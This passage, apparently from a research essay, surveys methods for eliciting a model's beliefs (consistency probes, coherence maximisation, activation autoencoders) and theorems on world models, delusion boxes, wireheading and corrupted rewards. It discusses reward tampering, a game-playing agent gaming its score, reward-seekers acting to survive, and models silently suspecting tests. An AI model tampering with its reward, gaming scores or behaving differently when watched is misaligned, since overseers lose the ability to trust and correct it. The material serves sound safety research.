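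A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be made to give any pattern of answers by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever its answer differs from the pattern. This leaves its score unchanged if the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike. The original term slightly favoured low ones, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.

This is a concrete case of the alternative systems objection. Twenty yes-no questions have more than a million possible patterns of answers, and every pattern can get a perfect score. Only one is entirely true, and the formula provides no basis for choosing it over the others.

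The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The probes that Burns and colleagues used can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so there are many patterns they can't pick out, at least if they have to work on new questions too. Which of the remaining patterns training finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations. That pattern might be truth, but requiring consistency doesn't ensure that it is.

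### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then added distracting features to the prompts. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of them instead perfectly distinguished the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

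The next test used opinions, which are more common in real datasets than the random word "banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of classifying the reviews.

This result has more than one explanation. The prompt had almost instructed the model to copy Alice, so her opinion was also the best clue to the next word. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have been detecting repeated words rather than an opinion. If Alice thinks the review is positive, only the text ending in "positive" repeats a word, so a probe that detects repetition would produce the same results.

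A third experiment avoids the repeated word. The prompt contained examples in which Alice identified the topic of a text. She answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she always answered wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then gave a new text that Alice had not yet classified. When that text was about a company, almost half the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, and the rest gave the correct one. The probes differed only in the random numbers that their training started from. The methods that ignore consistency were mostly accurate here.

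Researchers could add further consistency requirements, such as that the probability of "A and B" never exceeds that of A. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude the bananas but not Alice, since a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy the same requirements as the model's own. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because, to predict internet text, a model must represent what many groups and individuals believe.

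### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that is closer to coherence than to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. If xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label, the score of a set of labels is

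α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the weight of the first part. Giving every example the same label would make the labels very predictable, and the second part is there to prevent this. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B can't be better than A.

The researchers illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a test of computer code is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labelling the claims that favour honesty and correct code as true and the other two as false is consistent, but so is the opposite labelling, and both follow a pattern. The first labelling scores higher because the pretrained model has learned how people use the word "harmless". So the method scores some consistent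 labellings higher than others, but the difference comes from the model's training.

With thousands of examples, nobody can check every labelling. The search therefore builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the best.
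4. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), then return to step 2.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. At the start, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5, and after a thousand steps the chance is about 2%. Early on, the search can therefore escape a poor set of labels. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

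Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
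| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

On the first two tasks, the method did nearly as well as correct labels. The table's only human labels are for Alpaca, where one person labeled each training example and a vote among four people decided the test answers. On that task, the method predicted the majority opinion better than training on individual opinions did. On the blog posts, five human annotators were correct about 60% of the time, so training on human labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

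The researchers also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic model rather than people.

In one test, Wen and colleagues compared their method's labels with equally accurate labels that had randomly placed errors. The model did substantially better with the method's labels. This seems to be the opposite of majority-vote training, where random errors harmed the gradients less than systematic ones did. However, this test used the labels as examples in a prompt. Errors that fit how the model already interprets the task probably don't obscure what the task is, whereas random errors may.

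Removing the rule against contradictions lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to mutual predictability.

They also designed a task on which the method was bound to fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance. The reader's preference is consistent and easy to predict once known, but the pretrained model doesn't associate mentions of the sun with good poems.

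### Tests with harder data

Overseers would most want these methods for questions nobody can answer reliably. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient, because truth is often their most prominent feature, they contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question has an answer. The researchers removed these conveniences one at a time.

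They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes and a method in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels as a guide. They used this last method in place of internal coherence maximisation because earlier work had found that it was about as accurate and needed much less compute. They also tested whether probes trained on an easy task with known answers, judging which of two numbers is larger, would work on harder tasks.

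**Prominent features other than truth.** Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it was more prominent to the model.

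In another test, the methods classified political statements. They did well when prompted to judge whether a statement was left-wing. When prompted to judge whether it was factually correct, almost all of them still sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. An overseer who used such a method to check facts would get consistent answers, but they would mainly be about political leaning.

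**Unbalanced data.** Suppose overseers want to find malicious computer commands among thousands of safe ones. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where chance is 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on comparing numbers, which never uses the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

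Even these scores may be too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by detecting the weaker model's commands.

The third step of contrast-consistent search helps explain why balance matters. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the texts ending in "True" are true and all those ending in "False" are false. Subtracting each group's average, which is meant to remove the effect of the last word, then also removes much of the information about truth. As expected, the probes did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions. But they did as well as usual or better when trained only on incorrect ones, even though the same argument applies.

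**Questions without answers.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the value judgements scores in the middle. The researchers measured this by

½ Var(maths) / Var(all),

where Var is the variance of the scores and the two kinds of claim are equally common. If the maths scores are all +1 or −1, half of each, and the political scores are all 0, the measure is 1. If the political scores are also split between +1 and −1, it is 0.5. Every method without correct labels for the target data scored below 0.6, including some that were good at ranking the maths solutions. Contrast-consistent search partly sorted the claims by which dataset they came from.

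Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. The other trained a probe on the consistency formula and the easy labelled task together. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. For example, combinations of probes built from the directions of greatest variation were the only method that followed factual correctness more than political leaning.

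The researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", so an overseer without those answers might do even worse. That overseer also couldn't detect the failure, because a probe that sorts claims by politics can be just as confident and consistent as one that sorts them by truth.

### Where the supervision comes from

If consistency can't identify truth, it is puzzling that internal coherence maximisation works as well as it does. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain its success by the model's earlier training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

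log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where the probabilities come from a pretrained model. In the ideal case this is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Internal coherence maximisation is closely related, but predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

In the researchers' example, there is a 30% chance that a person has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise the person has mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with a 17.5% chance for each of the four combinations. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% against 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, because it has a 30% chance and every other pair has at most 17.5%.

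The example also shows that coherence and accuracy can conflict. Guessing mayonnaise twice gives the best chance of getting *both* answers right, but the expected number of right answers is 0.6, compared with 0.7 for guessing mustard and ketchup.

Coherence can also be measured in bits. The more probable the pretrained model considers the true answers, the fewer bits it takes to write them down using the model's probabilities. Let B be this number of bits. Qiu and colleagues consider a method that fits N labelled examples while favouring coherent answers, and prove that with probability 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

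1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

Suppose N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the true answers take 100 bits, but about 37% if they take 1,000. By a related theorem, the guarantee is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the data's source. This favours a pretrained model, which has learned from an enormous sample of text.

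These results are lower limits for bad cases, and the researchers stress that they don't show that coherence is better than other methods in practice. The results also depend on labelled examples, which internal coherence maximisation doesn't use. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the pretraining data can play the same role.

They consider the objection that the method might find a coherent conspiracy theory, and reply that such a theory would have low coherence because it would contradict much of what the model learned in pretraining. The results on TruthfulQA partly support this, since the method found the right labels even though people often repeat the misconceptions in that dataset. The model's training text presumably also contained many corrections. But the reply doesn't help where the training data are misleading, as when the vault's camera faces a photograph.

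In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately misleading ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much more probable the solutions to related problems became when taken together. Qiu and colleagues argue that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment can't support that claim, because GPT-5 was instructed to mislead and had no incentive to make its false solutions consistent with each other.

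Another experiment shows that pursuing coherence too far can reduce accuracy. A one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9% and typically came about halfway through. An overseer would need some correct answers to know when to stop.

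### What would count as a model's belief?

All these methods assume that the model has beliefs to find. A probe that gives the right answers may have found a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset but doesn't represent what the model believes. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

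In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers proposed four conditions for a representation in a model to count as belief-like. It should be accurate where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, which includes the narrower Bayesian sense of obeying the probability axioms. It should be uniform, so that the same representation works across subjects such as geography and medicine. And the model should use it to produce its output.

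Contrast-consistent search tests only a small part of the second condition. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for uniformity, since a probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. But Alice's opinion could be just as uniform if she had opinions on everything. The condition of use doesn't exclude her opinion either, because a model has to use it to write her next line. Requiring accuracy excludes it only where she is wrong and the overseers know it. Overseers can check accuracy on easy questions, but they then have to assume that the representation means the same thing on hard ones.

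In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Thomas Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model ought to be coherent. They measure the strength of a model's belief by the probabilities it gives to the next word, and argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. Inconsistency is a sign of error only if a model's outputs are meant to express a single view of the world. A model that only continues text makes no mistake if it contradicts itself when continuing an astrologer's column and then an astronomer's, because each output is a good prediction of what that author would write.

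### Turning activations into sentences

A yes-no probe can find only a feature that someone thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that produces written explanations without a question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training makes the average of

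‖h − reconstruction of h‖²

as small as possible. Compared with always guessing the average activation, the trained systems removed 60% to 80% of the error.

This formula doesn't reward a text for being true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the first copy for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. They tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

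The explanations are grounded in more than coherence, because they have to carry information about an actual activation. But that activation is part of the model's internal state, so even a perfect explanation would repeat the model's mistakes.

The researchers checked the explanations most directly by comparing them with the text the model had been reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the explanations' claims about this text and judged whether each was correct. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly constant as training improved the reconstructions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage never mentioned. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim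 harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

This check doesn't cover claims about what the model is thinking, because there is no text to compare them with. The researchers had to test those claims indirectly. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer. A separate technique, which traces how parts of the model influence its output, supported this account.

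In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer into English.

They also tested whether the model uses what an explanation describes, which is the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They asked the model for an odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often. But the effect is fragile, and the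 researchers had trouble reproducing the original behaviour on the public version of the model.

The largest set of experiments examined whether the model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. Explanations mentioned a test more often when the model was in one, and making the test questions more realistic tended to reduce these mentions. On 10 of 16 tests, the explanations suggested suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any. But on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's own words. The researchers had sampled only fifty words or word fragments from each long response, and even explanations taken right next to an openly stated suspicion often didn't mention it.

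## Does acting successfully keep a model tied to the world?

An explanation of a model's activations can tell us what the model represents, whether or not it is accurate. Acting on the model tests its accuracy. If a robot's model places a doorway a metre too far to the left, the robot hits the wall, however well its beliefs fit together. A system that keeps achieving its goals in many different situations must, it seems, have got something right about the world. If so, success would answer the isolation objection, because it depends on facts outside the system.

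Two recent theorems support this idea, but both assume that the agent actually succeeds. In training, the signal that an agent has succeeded is usually a number from a sensor.

### Reading causes off an agent's decisions

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem showing only that some best controller of a system responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state fits that description, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of that.

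Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result closer to the popular version. Their agent makes one decision in an environment whose variables influence one another. Somebody changes the environment, perhaps by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent about the change, but the agent gets no practice in the new conditions. If it still makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all those that influence its score.

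The proof finds the point at which the agent's answer changes. Suppose an agent has to say whether the vault's alarm is on or off, and scores 1 for a right answer. We want to know p, the probability that the alarm is off if somebody cuts the power.

1. We tell the agent that somebody has cut the power. It answers "off", so p is above one half.
2. We tell it that somebody has switched the alarm on directly. It answers "on".
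3. We tell it that a random draw decided between these two changes, with probability q for the power cut. The alarm is now off with probability qp.
4. We raise q from 0 until the answer changes from "on" to "off". The best answer changes when qp = 1/2, so p = 1/(2q).

If the answer changes at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with the power held on gives a second probability. If it differs from p, the power influences the alarm.

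Records of past nights could not have settled whether cutting the power disables the alarm. They might show that power cuts and alarm failures occur together, but they would look the same if faulty alarms were tripping the power, in which case cutting the power by hand would not affect the alarm. An agent that handles both kinds of change correctly has to distinguish these two causal explanations, even though both fit the records. This is progress against the alternative systems objection, because coherence alone gave no reason to prefer either explanation.

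The theorem has several conditions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that its score depends on, so the theorem covers forecasting the weather but not steering a robot. Richens and Everitt thought this condition served mainly to simplify the proof, and a follow-up, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extends the result to decisions that do affect those variables. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent that can always give the same answer doesn't need to know anything about the environment. Finally, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the scores but never their average.

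Real systems can't be expected to make perfect decisions, so Richens and Everitt also considered agents whose expected score falls short of the best possible by a small amount, called regret. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To decide well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

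### Long tasks need accurate probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. They assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. The agent is competent if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

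This proof also depends on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot stands before a stiff door that opens with probability P each time the robot pushes it. We give the robot two goals for its next 100 pushes, and it succeeds if it achieves either one. The first is to press a green button and then have the door open at most r times. The second is to press a red button and then have the door open more than r times. The robot can't influence how many pushes work, so it does best by pressing the button for the more probable result. If P is 0.7, the median number of successful pushes is 70, so the robot should press red when r is below 70 and green when r is 70 or more. We can therefore estimate P to within about 0.01 from the value of r at which the robot switches.

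A less competent robot may switch at the wrong value, but it can't be wrong by much without failing too often. In general, the policy determines an estimate of P that satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,000 steps. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error for goals of 10,000 steps is at most about 0.02. An agent can therefore fail most of the time and still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

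The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of setting off the sprinklers, with 100 steps and δ at 0.1, the error in the model's estimate of that chance could be as large as 0.005. That is five times the true probability, so the agent could meet the standard with a model in which the sprinklers never go off. Overseers may care a great deal about rare events, because a diamond can be lost in many unusual ways.

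Agents that pursue only immediate results need no model of this kind. To open the door with one push, the robot only has to know which push works best. The answer is the same whether two kinds of push work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's decisions.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models the researchers recovered were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

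The two theorems require an agent to know different things. An agent that pursues many goals in one environment can predict what its actions will do without knowing which of two simultaneous events caused the other. If the environment can change, the agent also needs to know which event caused the other.

### Whose idea of success?

The two theorems show only that an agent's decisions contain the information in its model. The agent might not use the model when it plans, and it might not tell anyone what the model contains. Friedl and colleagues proved that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honest reports, even when all the feedback is correct.

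The theorem of Richens and colleagues is also limited to agents that observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part. But if the diamond and a photograph of it produce identical readings whatever the agent does, the agent cannot behave differently in the two cases, however the theorem is extended.

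Richens and colleagues remark that their procedure for recovering an agent's world model from its choices also works if we assume only that those choices are good *according to the agent's own model*. It recovers that model with the same limit on the error, whether or not the model is accurate. For example, if an agent planned consistently for an imaginary building, we could reconstruct the imaginary building from its choices. The proof therefore connects the recovered model to the world only through the assumption that the agent's plans really work.

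Richens and colleagues count a plan as successful if the environment reaches the right state. But an agent in training usually learns from a reward, which is a reading like any other. The reconstruction by Richens and Everitt covers only the variables that influence the agent's score. If the score depends on the camera image and a photograph covers the lens, the diamond no longer influences the score. The agent could then make perfect decisions while knowing nothing about the diamond, unless it also had to do well after somebody removed the photograph.

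### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied what agents would do if they could choose their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that determines what the agent observes next. Until then, the box passes everything on unchanged. They considered four idealised agents that plan perfectly with unlimited computing power.

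The first tries to maximise its reward, which is always between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its two options compare as follows:

- If it tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 if there is a box and no less than 0 if there isn't. The expected reward is at least P.
- If it leaves the box alone, it gets r if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The expected reward is at most Pr + (1 − P).

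Using the box is certainly better once P > Pr + 1 − P. Moving the terms that contain P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that is 70% sure of the box can expect at least 0.7 from using it and at most 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 from honest work.

Many agents would use the box sooner than this, because the calculation assumes that an agent without a box could earn a perfect reward. If it would earn only 0.5 without a box too, it should use the box as soon as P passes 0.5. An agent that does very well honestly would wait longer, since the threshold is about 0.95 when r is 0.95. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r is, and Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

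The second agent tries to quickly reach a goal defined by what it observes, and it halves the goal's value for each step it takes. If honest work would take ten steps and the box could produce the right observations in seven, using the box is worth at least P/2⁷, while honest work is worth at most 1/2¹⁰. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds one eighth.

The third agent gets its reward for predicting its next observation correctly, so it will program the box to show something predictable, such as the same picture forever. A still photograph also brought the vault predictor's error down to zero, but this agent puts the picture there on purpose. An agent that trained itself by seeking low prediction error would therefore have a reason to cut itself off from the world.

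The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which Ring and Orseau define as ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Suppose that eight hypotheses remain, all of which include a working box. If the agent sees something in the world that only four of them predicted, it rules out the other four. If it programs the box to show it a picture, seeing that picture rules out none, because all eight predicted it. The agent might try the box a few times to learn how it works, but it has no reason to keep using it.

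Ring and Orseau argued for this result only for an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and merely expected a learning agent to behave similarly. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the argument holds only if the box can't generate truly random observations. Otherwise the agent might value endless noise as much as the world, since it can't predict noise either. An agent that seeks only knowledge also has no reason to keep the diamond safe, and might learn more by letting the thief in.

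Ring and Orseau presented all four results as arguments, not full proofs. If they are right, the predictor and the goal-seeker use the box to replace everything they observe, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker replaces only its reward, so it can still watch the world through its other observations. It also has reason to watch, because it keeps its perfect reward only as long as nobody interferes with it. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment could also rewrite the agent's program, a reward-seeker with a box would behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

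The delusion box is therefore compatible with the theorems of Richens et al. To tamper successfully, a reward-seeker needs an accurate model of the box, the wiring and the people who might disconnect it. Its success ties the model to whatever controls the reward, which may not include what overseers care about.

### Can an agent value the world instead of its readings?

Hibbard addresses the delusion box by calculating the agent's utility from its model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their well-being, and a film of happy dogs wouldn't change his view of how they are, because he knows it is a film. Similarly, a doctored picture of the diamond would add nothing to the utility of an agent whose model represented the picture as doctored.

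This works only if somebody can tell the agent which part of its model to value. The model doesn't exist when the designer writes the utility function, so the designer has to describe the dogs, perhaps with words and photographs, and hope the description matches the right structure in the model the agent later learns. Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

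In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to avoid writing the utility function by hand. "Wireheading" is a common name for tampering with one's own reward. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about which states are truly valuable, then tries to reach those states. They prove that this alone does not prevent wireheading, because the agent assigns every action exactly the value that a reward-seeker would.

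Everitt and Hutter solve this with a consistency requirement. For any state, the agent predicts both the reward it would observe there and the reward the state would deserve according to the agent's current beliefs about value. It may take an action only if these two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. Suppose a chess program can rig its sensor to report a win. It predicts with certainty that it would then observe a reward of 1. But if it hasn't yet learned which positions are wins, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, it gives the position only a one in three chance of deserving a 1. The predictions disagree, so the program may not rig the sensor. They prove that under this rule the agent's choice depends only on how valuable it expects the resulting state to be, and not on the reward it would observe.

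Requiring consistency helps here because it means comparing a belief about a reading with a belief about the world. But the designer must give the agent initial beliefs about value that match the rewards it would observe in every normal situation, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. They also assume that the reward sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

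### When the reward is already wrong

Sensors can also fail by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. It also cites a real program that played a boat-racing game and learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

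Their model covers accidents like these as well as deliberate tampering. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s is a corruption function that may differ between states. In most rooms it leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1. Regret is now the *true* reward an agent loses compared with the best agent that knows the environment.

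The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each environment with another in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

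For example, suppose a robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one possible environment, the shower is worth 1 and baking is worth 0. In another, the values are reversed and the readings are corrupt. The robot cannot tell the two environments apart, however much experience it has. If it spends a share f of its time in the shower, its average regret is 1 − f in the first environment and f in the second, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of them. This is a mathematical form of the alternative systems objection.

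Even under favourable assumptions, an agent can do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that truly good states are common, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. If 100 states might be corrupt and at most two are, an agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 0.99 out of a possible 1. So can an agent that treats observed reward as evidence and tries to maximise true reward, because it still has to choose a state based on the rewards it observes and may choose a corrupt one.

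### Decoupled feedback

Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to the agent learning about each state's value only from within that state. The robot learns the shower's value only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about a state's value without relying on sensor readings taken in that state. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask somebody there whether it should spend its day in the shower.

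Suppose a house has three rooms, and the robot knows that its feedback is unreliable in at most one of them. In the shower room, it receives feedback that the shower is worth 1. In the kitchen and the hall, people tell it that the shower is worth 0. If the shower were worth 1, the feedback would be wrong in two rooms, which the robot knows is impossible. So the shower is worth 0, and the feedback in the shower room is false. With ordinary rewards, the robot would have received feedback about the shower only in the shower room.

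More generally, suppose that feedback is corrupt in at most q states. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can learn about the state from at least one place that it knows to be safe, such as the laboratory.
- The agent can learn about the state from more than 2q places, so that the correct reports always win a majority vote.

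These conditions are easier to meet with some kinds of feedback than with others. A supervisor in the laboratory can assess a description of any situation. Stories can also describe almost anything, and the agent can hear them in many places. Watching a person act is less helpful, because it mostly reveals the value of places the person could soon reach. If the agent misperceives people's actions in one room, it may have no other evidence about that room.

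The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but the time may be very long. For an agent that explores at random, the proof gives an upper limit of

4 · D · A²ᴰ · S³

steps on average, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D is the longest average journey between two states by the best route. With ten states, four actions and D equal to 3, this comes to about 49 million steps. A sensible agent would explore much faster. A more serious restriction is that the agent must always be able to get back from wherever it goes. An agent can't safely learn the value of losing the diamond by losing it.

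Decoupled feedback also depends on the kind of independence that made agreement among cameras informative. The limit q rules out a single cause corrupting the feedback everywhere, a possibility that the camera calculation included through the probability t. Everitt and colleagues accept that without such a limit, an agent can't distinguish an environment with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt. If the supervisor in the laboratory judges the vault by the same doctored video, asking from somewhere else doesn't help, because the supervisor will make the same error wherever the robot asks.

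If better feedback isn't available, the agent can still optimise less hard by quantilising, which means visiting every state and then picking one at random from those with high observed rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the shower because nothing else scores as highly, whereas a random choice among many good states will probably miss it. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and truly good states are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06. This method works only if uncorrupted high-scoring states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

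### Agents that exploit a learned simulator

The systems Zhu describes, which learn to act from simulated experience, can score highly without affecting the real world. When an agent trains inside a learned world model, the model's mistakes are part of the agent's environment, and some of them will help it score higher.

A search for good plans finds these mistakes even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 plans would work equally well, but the model's forecast for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the best forecast will look about 25 points better than it is, or about 15 points better if there are only ten plans. The same effect made a planner's search for good pictures raise the chance of tampering.

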